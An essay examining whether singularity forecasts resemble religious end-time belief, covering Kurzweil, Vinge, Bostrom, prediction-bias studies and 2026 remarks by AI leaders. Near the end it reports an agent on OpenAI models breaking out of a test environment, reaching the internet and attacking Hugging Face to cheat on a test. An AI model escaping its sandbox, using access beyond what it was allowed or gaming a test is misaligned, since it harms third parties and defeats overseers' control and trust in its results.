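Lindsey thought technology mostly made human wickedness more destructive, and that only God could rescue the world. Kurzweil expects technology to rescue it, and something like God to appear at the end of history instead of the beginning. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's story people start the process but superhuman minds finish it.

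Warren's and Bell's beliefs are harder to match with the singularity. Warren calls it futile to speculate about when Christ will return. He thinks people need to improve their character, and he tells his readers that they will never become gods. Bell expects heaven to arrive on this earth and thinks God wants human partners in the work. Someone who had read only Warren would probably not find Kurzweil's timetable very Christian. The popular comparison with the Rapture depends on choosing Lindsey's kind of Christianity, which many Christians reject.

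Theologians have a more basic objection, which concerns the body. Noreen Herzfeld, whom Geraci and Robinson mention, argued in 2002 that advocates of a digital afterlife were at odds with most of what Christianity promises. Christianity traditionally teaches that God raises the dead and gives them bodies again. Even Lindsey assured his readers that they would not "wander about as disembodied spirits". Kurzweil, by contrast, wrote that people do not always need real bodies, since a virtual one will do in a virtual world.

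Herzfeld's objection is a good one against equating uploading with the resurrection, but it is weaker against comparing uploading with ordinary believers' idea of heaven. Many people imagine that the soul leaves the body and goes to heaven, which is rather like uploading.

### Rupture or progress?

Premillennialists expect God to interrupt history, while postmillennialists expect people to build a golden age gradually. The National Humanities Center gives American examples of both. Many evangelicals in the early nineteenth century were postmillennialists who campaigned against slavery and drink and for better schools and prisons, confident that Christ was already defeating evil. The premillennialist William Miller believed that Jesus would return between March 1843 and March 1844.

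Vinge's singularity is closer to the kind of event Miller predicted, because it comes suddenly and puts beings greater than human in charge from then on. But Miller was sure that Christ's return would be good for the faithful, while Vinge was not sure the singularity would be good for anyone.

Kurzweil's singularity combines features of postmillennial and premillennial belief. It grows out of centuries of human work, which fits Crockford's postmillennial reading, but Kurzweil also sets a date, as Miller did. Cole-Turner focuses on the date rather than the process that produces the change, so he compares Kurzweil with Lindsey, a premillennialist.

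More's Surge is the closest of the three to postmillennialism, because people bring it about through their own efforts and it reaches them at different times. But the evangelical reformers thought Christ guaranteed the result, whereas More denied that it was inevitable. Without that guarantee, postmillennialism is just a hope for progress, which many people have held without any religion.

### Fatalists and messiahs

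Hughes uses "millennialism" broadly, for the expectation that a perfect world will replace this one and that a redeemer will defeat the wicked and raise up the righteous. He was trying to identify the mistakes this thinking encourages. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, lists four of them in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008): utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity, and exclusive messianism, the belief that salvation depends on one chosen person or group. Cannon found the list useful for criticising his fellow Mormons.

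Hughes's 2012 article has examples of all four among people who expect a singularity. Kurzweil is the optimist. The pessimist is the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who thinks a disaster with runaway machines is more likely. The fatalists believe that technology advances by itself and that wars, bans and incompetence can hardly slow it down.

Hughes used Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute as his example of messianism. The institute was a small organisation that wanted to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, which Hughes called a form of magical thinking. The description fits the plan better than it fits its members' reasons for adopting it. Very few researchers were working on the problem at the time, and a small group can take on an enormous task because nobody else has. The group becomes messianic if its members believe that only they could ever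 do it.

Many Singularitarians reject the comparison. Hughes quotes a Wikipedia list of differences, presumably written by one of them. According to the list, people cause the singularity, its outcome is uncertain, insiders get no special privileges and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. The list is a fair description of Vinge's essay but a poor one of Moravec, who wrote that faster beings may eat humans who stay too long on "slow Earth". Hughes reads that as damnation for late adopters.

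### Eight features in three texts

General statements about "the singularity" and "religion" therefore tend to be true of some authors and false of others. The table shows whether each of eight features of end-time belief appears in one text by Kurzweil, one by Vinge and one by Bostrom. Lindsey's book has all eight.

| Feature | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | Vinge's 1993 essay | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
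|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent rupture | Partly: he gives a date, 2045, but the growth is smooth | Yes: probably by 2030, "perhaps in the blink of an eye" | Partly: he thinks the change would probably be explosive but gives no date |
| Perfected world | Yes: "dumb" matter turns into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" | No: human extinction is one possible outcome | Partly: a wonderful future is possible, but doom may be the default |
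| New bodies | Yes: people merge with machines and change their bodies as they like | Partly: people may become superhuman by linking themselves to computers | Partly: copying a brain into a computer is one route to superintelligence |
| A saved group | No: new technology is expensive at first, then cheap enough for everyone | No: extinction would take everyone | No: he wants superintelligence to benefit all of humanity |
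| An outside agent | Partly: evolution drives the process, but people build the machines | Partly: the machines escape human control, but people build them | Partly: one AI may come to control the world, but people build it |
| Moral judgement | No: a person only has to live until the technology arrives | No: superhuman minds may treat people as people treat animals | No: an AI that wants paperclips uses up good and bad people alike |
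| Certainty | Yes: wars and depressions have not slowed the trend | Partly: if it can happen, it will | No: the risk deserves attention even if it is fairly improbable |
| Revelation | No: he relies on charts of past progress | No: he extrapolates from computer hardware | No: he relies on economics, computer science and surveys of experts |

Of the three technologists, Kurzweil has the most in common with Lindsey and Bostrom the least. But the features are not equally important, so the number they share with Lindsey doesn't measure how religious their views are. For a Christian like Lindsey, moral judgement and revelation are close to the centre. People need saving because they have sinned, and they know how to be saved because God has told them. None of the technologists has anything like this. As Geraci and Robinson point out, an apocalypse in the strict sense is a text that recounts a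 divine revelation, so none of these works is one.

The row on the outside agent also leaves out a large difference. Lindsey's God made the world and can end it without help, whereas a superintelligence would exist only if engineers built one. Kurzweil thinks the engineers cannot all be stopped, which makes the process he describes seem like an outside force, but it still consists of human decisions until the machines take over.

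### Doom without salvation

A forecast in which machines kill everyone and nothing good follows is difficult to classify. Crockford calls the pessimistic view a form of apocalyptic thinking, which fits the everyday use of "apocalypse" for any enormous catastrophe. But Bostrom's worst case, which leaves nobody better off, lacks the perfected age that follows the catastrophe in a religious apocalypse. Revelation was meant to comfort its readers, because their persecutors would lose and they would live in the New Jerusalem.

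*Superintelligence* also describes a hopeful outcome, in which people solve the problem of control and their descendants could have billions of years of good lives across the galaxies. Predicting two extreme outcomes doesn't require religious reasons, since a doctor may have medical reasons for telling a patient that an operation will either cure or kill them. A reader could still see a resemblance to heaven and hell, with a few experts controlling which one people reach.

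Bostrom's warning resembles the biblical story of Jonah more than an apocalypse. Jonah warned Nineveh that it would fall in forty days, but the people changed their ways and God spared the city. Apocalypses usually describe a future that God has already fixed, whereas the disaster Jonah predicted could be averted, as could the one Bostrom describes. Cannon similarly tells Mormons who think disaster is inevitable that scripture gives them precedent for treating such prophecies as warnings. Still, most warnings are conditional, including non-religious ones such as the health warnings on cigarette packets.

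The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied both the hopeful and the fearful, and Geraci and Robinson summarise her as arguing that anxiety lies behind both attitudes. Her example of "existential hope" is a transhumanist conference at a British university, where speakers wanted technology to abolish suffering and death. Her example of "existential despair" comes from LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded.

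In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, designed to do as much good as possible, might punish people who knew it could be built but did not help. It might torment simulated copies of those who had died. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Other forum members said they had heard the same story in Sunday school.

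Roko's argument is about as close as this literature comes to a Last Judgement. It even includes the revenge on unbelievers that the Singularitarians' list rules out. But it was one member's thought experiment, never a shared creed, and the forum's founder tried to suppress it. In a 2016 survey, 84 percent of the LessWrong members who answered a question about religion held no religious views.

Singler's explanation fits both of her groups, but anxiety is too common to distinguish religious thinking from other kinds. People who buy fire insurance are anxious too. The anxious people's beliefs, and their grounds for holding them, matter more for the comparison.

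### The missing enemy

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, argues in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Geraci leaves out race, colonialism and Islam. He objects to Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns", asking who "we" are, since most of the world's people are not heirs to Western Christianity.

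His best evidence is historical. Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages, greatly influenced later ideas of progress. He also identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem, as a figure of the Antichrist. Columbus held Joachim's views and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. For much of its history, then, Western apocalypticism had a human enemy, identified by name and religion, whom Geraci hardly mentions. Geraci and Robinson welcomed the criticism.

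Ali also argues that talk of AI as an existential risk may help to preserve white dominance at a time when others are challenging it. He allows that this may be only rhetoric and that the movement has other causes. The evidence for this argument is weaker. He points out that the people involved are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, but that doesn't explain why they are worried about AI.

Ali's historical point may weaken Geraci's comparison more than Ali intended. If a hated enemy was central to Christian apocalypticism, the table needs another row, and Kurzweil would get a "no" in it, because the enemies in his book are ageing, forgetfulness and death. Ali might reply that the human enemy is still there but unnamed, though it is hard to see what evidence could count against that.

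### What counts as a religion?

Some scholars define religion by its content, such as gods, spirits and revealed truths. Others define it by its function, which is usually to give people meaning, a community and hope in the face of death. Many arguments about whether belief in the singularity is religious are disagreements about which definition to use.

The resemblance in content is fairly weak. Hughes reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which more than nine out of ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, and about two-thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise without a god. Only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050, so the survey is indirect evidence about those who did. Kurzweil is a partial exception because he expects a God, but that God does not exist yet and so cannot have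 revealed anything.

Geraci reaches a different answer because he defines religion more broadly. He follows the historian David Chidester, who describes religion as a negotiation over "what it means to be human", with the superhuman on one side and the subhuman on the other. Any book about superintelligence fits this description, but so does a book arguing that machines will never think, which suggests the definition is too broad to settle much. On a similar basis, Geraci and Robinson say engineers who promise immortal minds in machines are doing religious work and competing with the churches.

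The same survey can support either side. Nine in ten members said that their idea of the meaning of life came from human responsibility and opportunity, not from divine revelation. They were rejecting the content of religion, but their idea served one of its traditional functions by answering a question that people used to take to a priest.

At the British conference, the organisers were looking for one ultimate truth on which to base all of ethics. Singler remarked that this sounded rather like the way believers talk about God. She was thinking of the place the organisers' beliefs had in their lives, but they strongly denied the likeness, probably because they were thinking of what they believed.

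A functional definition of religion applies more easily to people than to forecasts. Someone who expects the singularity in 2045, thinks about it when a parent dies and spends every weekend with others who expect it has something much like a religion. An engineer who reads *Superintelligence* for work, accepts every argument in it and expects the singularity in the same year has no new religion if the book brings neither comfort nor company.

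## Does the resemblance to religion count against the forecast?

Anyone who dismisses the forecast because the singularity resembles a religious belief about the end times needs a reason to connect that resemblance with what machines will be able to do. Some people conclude from the resemblance that the singularity probably won't happen, or that governments can ignore anyone who warns about it. Bostrom and More drew neither conclusion.

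In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) argues that because warnings about superintelligence resemble end-time stories, "the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy" and are more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties. Thelot divides end-time stories into six stages: the world is in a bad state, someone prophesies a catastrophe, a time of trials begins, humanity comes close to destruction, a god or a sudden breakthrough saves it, and a perfect age follows. Thelot finds the same stages in the warnings about superintelligence, with mass unemployment among the trials and the researcher who makes AI safe as the saviour.

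This scheme also fits real dangers. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An asteroid on course for Earth would bring a warning, a period of panic, a threat to human survival and possibly a rescue, but no government should ignore it because it fits this pattern. In a 2022 test, NASA changed a harmless asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

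The scheme also combines the views of people who disagree. Thelot takes the perfect age from optimists such as Kurzweil and the near-extinction from pessimists, then describes the catastrophe as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That is true in Revelation, but pessimists such as Bostrom think people can avoid the catastrophe and would gain nothing by going through it.

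Thelot also points out that AI systems already do harm, for example when facial recognition misidentifies Black people. Governments have good reason to deal with this whether or not warnings about superintelligence sound like the Bible.

The less often true forecasts of enormous change sound religious, the more the resemblance should lower confidence in this one. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 10 percent chance and then learns how religious it sounds. If nine in ten false forecasts of this kind sound religious, and eight in ten true ones do, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence) lowers the estimate only to 9 percent. If only two in ten true ones do, the estimate falls to a little over 2 percent.

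A large share of true forecasts probably sound religious. Religions have promised most of the things people badly want, such as an end to illness and death, so even a correct forecast of one of them would sound religious. For the resemblance to count heavily against a forecast, critics have to show that something about religious-sounding forecasts tends to make them false.

### Where the belief came from

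One reason the resemblance might count against the forecast is that its ideas may come from religion. Geraci traces belief in uploading to Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, thinks it obvious that the hope of living on as software comes directly from religion, since even a firm atheist cannot avoid the influence of an idea as common as the afterlife.

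They may both be right, but this would not make the belief false. Judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, disliked how much this resembled a creation story. It did resemble one, but in 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow left over from the hot early universe, and most physicists came to accept that Lemaître had been broadly right.

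A belief's origin matters when nothing else supports the belief. If a man expects his house to burn down because he dreamt it, his neighbours have no reason to worry until someone finds a faulty wire. Kurzweil's idea that the universe will "wake up" looks more doubtful if he got it from Teilhard, because he offers little independent support for it. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can be judged without knowing what gave him the idea, because anyone can check its steps.

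A critic of the singularity on LessWrong made a more careful version of the argument from origin. The critic thought belief in the singularity and religious belief probably appeal to the same habits of mind. This was a reason to suspect that people had singled out the singularity before they had the evidence to justify it, though it did not make the singularity wrong. The next fifty years could go in countless ways, and someone who grew up with stories about a final transformation may think of that outcome first, look for evidence of it and never compare it with duller futures such as More's Surge.

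That is fair advice, and people can follow it by making the comparison. The rest of the exchange was less useful, because it was about Yudkowsky's religious background, which has no bearing on whether an AI can improve itself. A defender objected that Yudkowsky had never been a Christian, and the critic answered that Yudkowsky grew up in a mostly Protestant country and that Judaism has its own apocalyptic beliefs.

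### Two hundred failed dates

Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the world was about to end. An old formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace covers cases like this. If something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it will happen in the next is

1 / (n + 2)

With 200 failures, that comes to 1 in 202, or about half a percent.

Laplace's formula assumes that the next trial is of the same kind as the others, which is exactly what people who expect a singularity deny. Most of the predictions on the list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Their failure is excellent evidence that people cannot work out the date of the end from scripture, but Vinge worked out his from computer hardware. Besides, nobody would be left to add a successful prediction of human extinction to the list. It could contain only failures of that kind, however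 dangerous the past had been. (Predictions of the Rapture do not have this excuse, since the Rapture would leave plenty of witnesses behind.)

Earlier forecasts of AI are a fairer comparison, and many of them failed too. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be capable of any human work by 1985. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Moravec's date was 2010. Mathematical forecasts can also fail, as von Foerster's doomsday equation did when its date passed in November 2026.

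This record is a good reason to distrust anyone's date, including Kurzweil's 2045, but it is weaker evidence that the event will never happen. People who expected to fly in heavier-than-air machines were repeatedly wrong before the first successful powered flight in 1903.

A critic who counts only the optimistic predictions that failed will get a lopsided picture, because predictions that machines would fail also belong in the record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) assesses five well-known cases, including both the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began.

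### Do forecasters expect AI just in time?

If people believe in the singularity because they don't want to die, they should tend to expect it shortly before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, partly after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. AI Impacts, in *The Maes-Garreau Law*, repeats a story Kelly heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that Maes had collected public predictions of uploading and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. In the story, the two years matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

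*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) tested the law on a larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. They then calculated how many years before or after that death the AI was predicted to arrive.

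If the law held, most of the results would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero. Sotala also tried a rougher count that assumed a lifespan of eighty years for nearly everyone. In that count, the predicted date for AI fell within the predictor's lifetime in 31 cases and after it in 34. People who believed in AI as a way to escape death would be unlikely to predict that it would arrive after they died.

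AI Impacts calculated the correlation between the predictors' ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned eighty, a thirty-year-old would expect to wait fifty years and a sixty-year-old twenty, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Armstrong and Sotala did find that predictions clustered, with 34 of the 95 putting AI between 16 and 25 years away. A date in that range is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, and far enough off that nobody can prove the researcher wrong before retirement. Choosing dates for those reasons would also be a bias, though it would come more from career interests than from a hope of salvation. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a prediction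 from 1970 that allowed a hundred years for AI could not have failed by 2012.

A participant in the LessWrong thread *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* noticed that the predictors very rarely cited each other and that many dates looked like individual guesses. This does not make the dates more reliable, but people repeating a creed would be more likely to cite the same authority.

One of the paper's best-known findings turned out to be a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a column in the spreadsheet. It recorded how people had arrived at their predictions and not whether they were experts, so Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong worked out new figures with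 better groups:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The error does not affect the comparison with lifespans, which did not use that column. But in the new figures, researchers on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, were the most likely to expect it soon. Wishful thinking may have shortened their estimates, or people who already thought it was close may have been more likely to choose that work. Armstrong also warned that the data were very sparse.

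Human-level AI would not in itself save anyone's life, but uploading or the singularity might. AI Impacts therefore thinks the Maes–Garreau law could still hold for predictions about those two, though nobody has tested this properly. Kurzweil fits the law only loosely, since he will be 97 in 2045, although he expects medicine to keep him alive until then.

The wish to live forever also cannot explain why some forecasters expect machines to kill everyone. Some of these forecasters may enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history, but that is a different bias and would need its own test.

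### Is it a matter of faith?

Some philosophers have made a different charge, that believers in the singularity don't have enough evidence for their belief, whatever their motives. Two chapters in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) make this charge.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare the singularity with miracles such as the Resurrection, because both are momentous events that nobody now alive has seen. They distinguish three kinds of people who believe in such events: rationalists, who have a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable; empiricists, who have seen the event; and fideists, who believe with little or no evidence. To find out which kind believers in the singularity are, they examine Chalmers's three-step argument from human-level AI to superintelligence.

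Human minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can do, in which case people could never build an AI as intelligent as themselves. Nobody has ruled this out, so the first step, that people will create human-level AI, is not certain. Bringsjord and colleagues argued that it was not even probable, given what computers could do in 2012. A toddler was much better at conversation than any of them. No computer could take the mathematical definition of any simple function and write a program to calculate it, as students do in introductory classes. Bringsjord and colleagues had also looked for an explanation of how intelligence beyond the human level would differ from ours, apart from being faster, and found none.

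Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, wrote that nobody should take belief in the singularity seriously except perhaps as "a religious view of the lowest order". They later concluded that believers in the singularity were fideists, but added that this "in no way implies that S is false", where S is the claim that the singularity will occur.

The argument does not justify the label "fideist", which means a person who believes on faith rather than evidence. Someone who studied the progress of computers and concluded that human-level AI was probable may have judged the evidence badly, but, like a weather forecaster who is often wrong, they still relied on evidence.

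In another respect, their standard is too generous. Suppose each step of Chalmers's argument has a 60 percent chance of being true if the steps before it are. The chance of the conclusion is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Someone who believed in the singularity would still count as a rationalist by their standard, because every premise is probable.

Vinge replied in the same book that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. To picture what superhuman intelligence might be, he suggested imagining a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and then imagining it running much faster. He also thought that the computers of 2012 could probably already write the simple programs that Bringsjord and his co-authors had in mind. Michael Anissimov also replied,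 arguing that there is no good reason to think the brain does anything that an ordinary computer could not do.

AI has since surpassed the toddlers and beginning programmers with whom it was compared. By 2026 more than a billion people used AI, often in ordinary conversation, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that directly perceived facts of this kind count "not in favor of S, but against it", but by the same standard the facts of 2026 count in favour of S.

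Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, wrote the other chapter, which is mainly about the hope that people will live forever as software. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern of information, so preserving the pattern preserves the person. Proudfoot objects that a company could run two copies of the same mind. If each copy is the original person, they must be the same person as each other, yet one could be writing a novel while the other was asleep.

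Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he keeps the theory anyway. Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to be false. The comparison is good because Kurzweil raises the objection himself and does not answer it.

Heylighen, who commented on the chapter, dismissed the argument about copies as "analytic nitpicking", because personal identity is vague in ordinary life too. He still doubted that a person could come back as software long after death, without continuity or a body. Whoever is right, machines could far surpass people without making them immortal.

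### Revelation, certainty and magic

Defenders often answer the comparison with religion by listing differences. In the LessWrong exchange, the defender wrote that religious believers rely on revelation, claim certainty and appeal to the supernatural, whereas believers in the singularity rely on public reasoning, admit uncertainty and appeal to material causes. The critic conceded the point about revelation but had the impression that most believers in the singularity thought it "pretty much inevitable" unless a major catastrophe prevented it.

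Each of these differences is real in some cases, but the defender overstated them all. Vinge thought there might never be a singularity, but Kurzweil thinks nobody can stop the process. Religious thinkers also argue in public, and some admit uncertainty. The philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued only that the existence of God is more probable than not, which is a weaker claim than many people make about AI.

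An event can also have a material cause and still be unlikely. The simulated resurrection that Moravec expects involves no magic, but Proudfoot points out that the traces people leave behind would fit many different pasts, and nobody has explained how a machine could identify the real one.

Readers of a blog by Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, had a longer argument in 2007. One of them, signing as "Utilitarian", listed what seemed to be Carrico's views, among them that believers in the singularity were religious cultists. Utilitarian agreed that belief in the singularity and religion had somewhat similar motives, but added that homeopathy and antibiotics also share a motive. People take both to get well, though only antibiotics work. Utilitarian wrote that "analysis of substance seems unavoidable."

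Another reader replied that nobody inside the movement was analysing the substance impartially, "because of the cultism". The reader remembered a man on a mailing list who scolded himself, apparently in earnest, for almost destroying the world at Christmas by trying to write an AI. Nobody else on the list seemed to find this odd. Utilitarian agreed that the man had posed almost no danger, but replied that the movement had no single guru and that its best-known members criticised each other a good deal.

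If the charge of cultism is true, people should not rely on the group's own verdict. Outsiders can still examine the argument, as Chalmers and Bringsjord did a few years later. Utilitarian also claimed that the case for the singularity was far better supported than religious claims. That comparison might matter to a believer choosing between the two, but a government would need to know more before acting.

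The reader who raised the cultism charge also worried about fanaticism and quoted a 1959 interview with Bertrand Russell. Russell, thinking of the burning of heretics, said that if a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what they think is probably true. Utilitarian objected that this rule would forbid nearly all political action, because one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to a half.

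Utilitarian's objection overlooks Russell's condition that the rule covers only actions that do great harm. A campaigner who fails to change a policy has usually done no great harm, so the rule doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to cheap precautions against superintelligence either. A government that thought the danger had a 5 percent chance of being real could pay for safety research and lose only the money if the danger wasn't real. But the same 5 percent chance would be a terrible reason to start a war, because a war does great harm whether or not the danger is real.

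### John Horgan changes his mind

The science journalist John Horgan has dismissed the singularity as a cult for many years, but he no longer thinks people can ignore it. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil before hundreds of enthusiasts at the Singularity Summit in San Jose and reminded them that science had made little progress against cancer or schizophrenia and could not explain how brains make minds. That year he also wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that scientists and engineers should be solving the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity".

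In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls this as a time when he could treat the subject as a joke. He now takes it seriously "for two reasons: ChatGPT and Trump". ChatGPT surprised him. He expects the AI boom to collapse, but he thinks the technology will stay and is already changing the culture. By "Trump" he means the believers' political power. Some of the world's richest men hold some version of the idea, and they had become close to a president who encouraged investment in AI and cut its regulation. Horgan fears that AI will damage the environment, increase inequality, weaken democracy and make a world war more likely.

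He has changed his mind a good deal about the believers' influence but much less about their forecast. He stands by what he wrote in 2008 and still cites cancer, mental illness and the mind as evidence of the limits of science.

Even so, Horgan has good reason to reject Thelot's conclusion about policy. A belief can matter to a government, whether or not it is true, because powerful people act on it. If a president's closest advisers expected the Rapture next year, an official who thought this was nonsense would still have to take an interest in their plans.

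### The evidence of 2026

Horgan was right to look at what science could and could not do, because that is evidence about the forecast itself. In mathematics, that evidence changed quickly. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work and progress that needs new insights, which is much harder to predict. Their examples of the second kind included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They thought its age was a hint that nobody was close to solving it. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI.

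In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", the LessWrong writer djbinder counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved by early December 2026. Thirty-two were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and over sixty times the earlier rate.

These results are good evidence for part of what Good described. His ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including mathematics, where many people expected human insight to be hard to replace. But mathematics is unusually suitable for AI because proofs can be checked line by line, so success there is weaker evidence about work with no clear right answer. Evidence about whether machines will design better machines comes from AI research, where OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour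 tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March.

None of this evidence depends on how religious the forecast sounds, but it supports some parts of the forecast more than others. Someone who became much more confident in an intelligence explosion during 2026 would have gained almost no new reason to think that a copied mind is the same person as the original, or that future machines will bring back the dead.

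## Who dropped the word, and did the replacements escape its associations?

In 2012, Hughes used the Singularity Institute as his example of messianism. On 30 January 2013, the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its director gave a commercial reason for the change, rather than a wish to escape the many jokes about the Rapture.

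### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

In *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters that Singularity University had taken over the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, a teaching organisation in Silicon Valley. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the university.

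The announcement does not mention religion, and Muehlhauser wrote that staff and supporters had "positive associations" with the old name. When the institute was choosing the new one, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they recommended a very general name, like those of university departments (MIRI, 2013). That advice would count against any name that contains a theory about the future, whether or not the theory sounds religious.

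The LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* welcomed the name change for reasons similar to those Bostrom gave a year later. Its writer thought the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations". This was one supporter's opinion and doesn't show why the institute changed its name. The institute might have kept the old name for years if Singularity University had not wanted the conference.

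The institute kept its mission of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. Anyone who had found that mission messianic therefore had no reason to change their mind when the institute changed its name in 2013.

### The heads of the laboratories

The people who build AI did not generally follow MIRI in dropping the word. Kurzweil kept "singularity" in the title of his 2024 book, and by 2026 the leaders of several AI companies were using it too, though not all of them meant Kurzweil's merging of people and machines.

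Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is calmer. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back.

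That is true at every point on an exponential curve. If computers double in power every year, next year's gain is always as large as everything achieved so far, and last year's gain was half of what exists now, so an engineer in 1975 would have had the same view as Altman in 2025. Unless something else changed in between, people have been in this kind of singularity for as long as the curve has been exponential.

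Altman has also changed his account of when the singularity happens. In July 2026 he announced that it had arrived, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Less than five months later, on a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

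He may just use the word loosely, but in December he seemed to have something more specific in mind. He was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, and have nothing go wrong. He wanted governments to limit how far AI may outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". This is much closer to a prediction horizon than to a smooth curve. People could also choose not to cross this horizon, at least until they become smarter themselves, which Altman expects. His 2025 metaphor of crossing a black hole's event horizon does not suit this 2026 policy, because a traveller who has crossed one no longer has that choice.

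Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity* reports that he had debated the line with colleagues beforehand. He explained that to him the word means "the era that we're in", which is confusing, because being at the foothills implies that the singularity is still ahead. A month later, in a conversation recorded by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AI with the full range of human abilities could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, this would take a decade, which is extremely fast but still slow enough to fit More's "Surge".

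The clearest case of people using the word to mean different things followed an accident. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Elon Musk replied to a post about this and other advances with "We are in the Singularity." Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals or found a way to sustain itself. It was still attempting a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could shut it down.

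Musk and Jackson could have agreed on every detail of the attack and still disagreed about whether the word "singularity" applied. Bostrom had described this kind of "purely verbal question" in 1998.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave economists and officials a more careful account in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that October. He said, "The singularity is here," meaning that AI had begun to speed up science so much that people would struggle to keep pace (Clark, 2026, published in *Import AI 477*). His evidence included mathematical results, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely.

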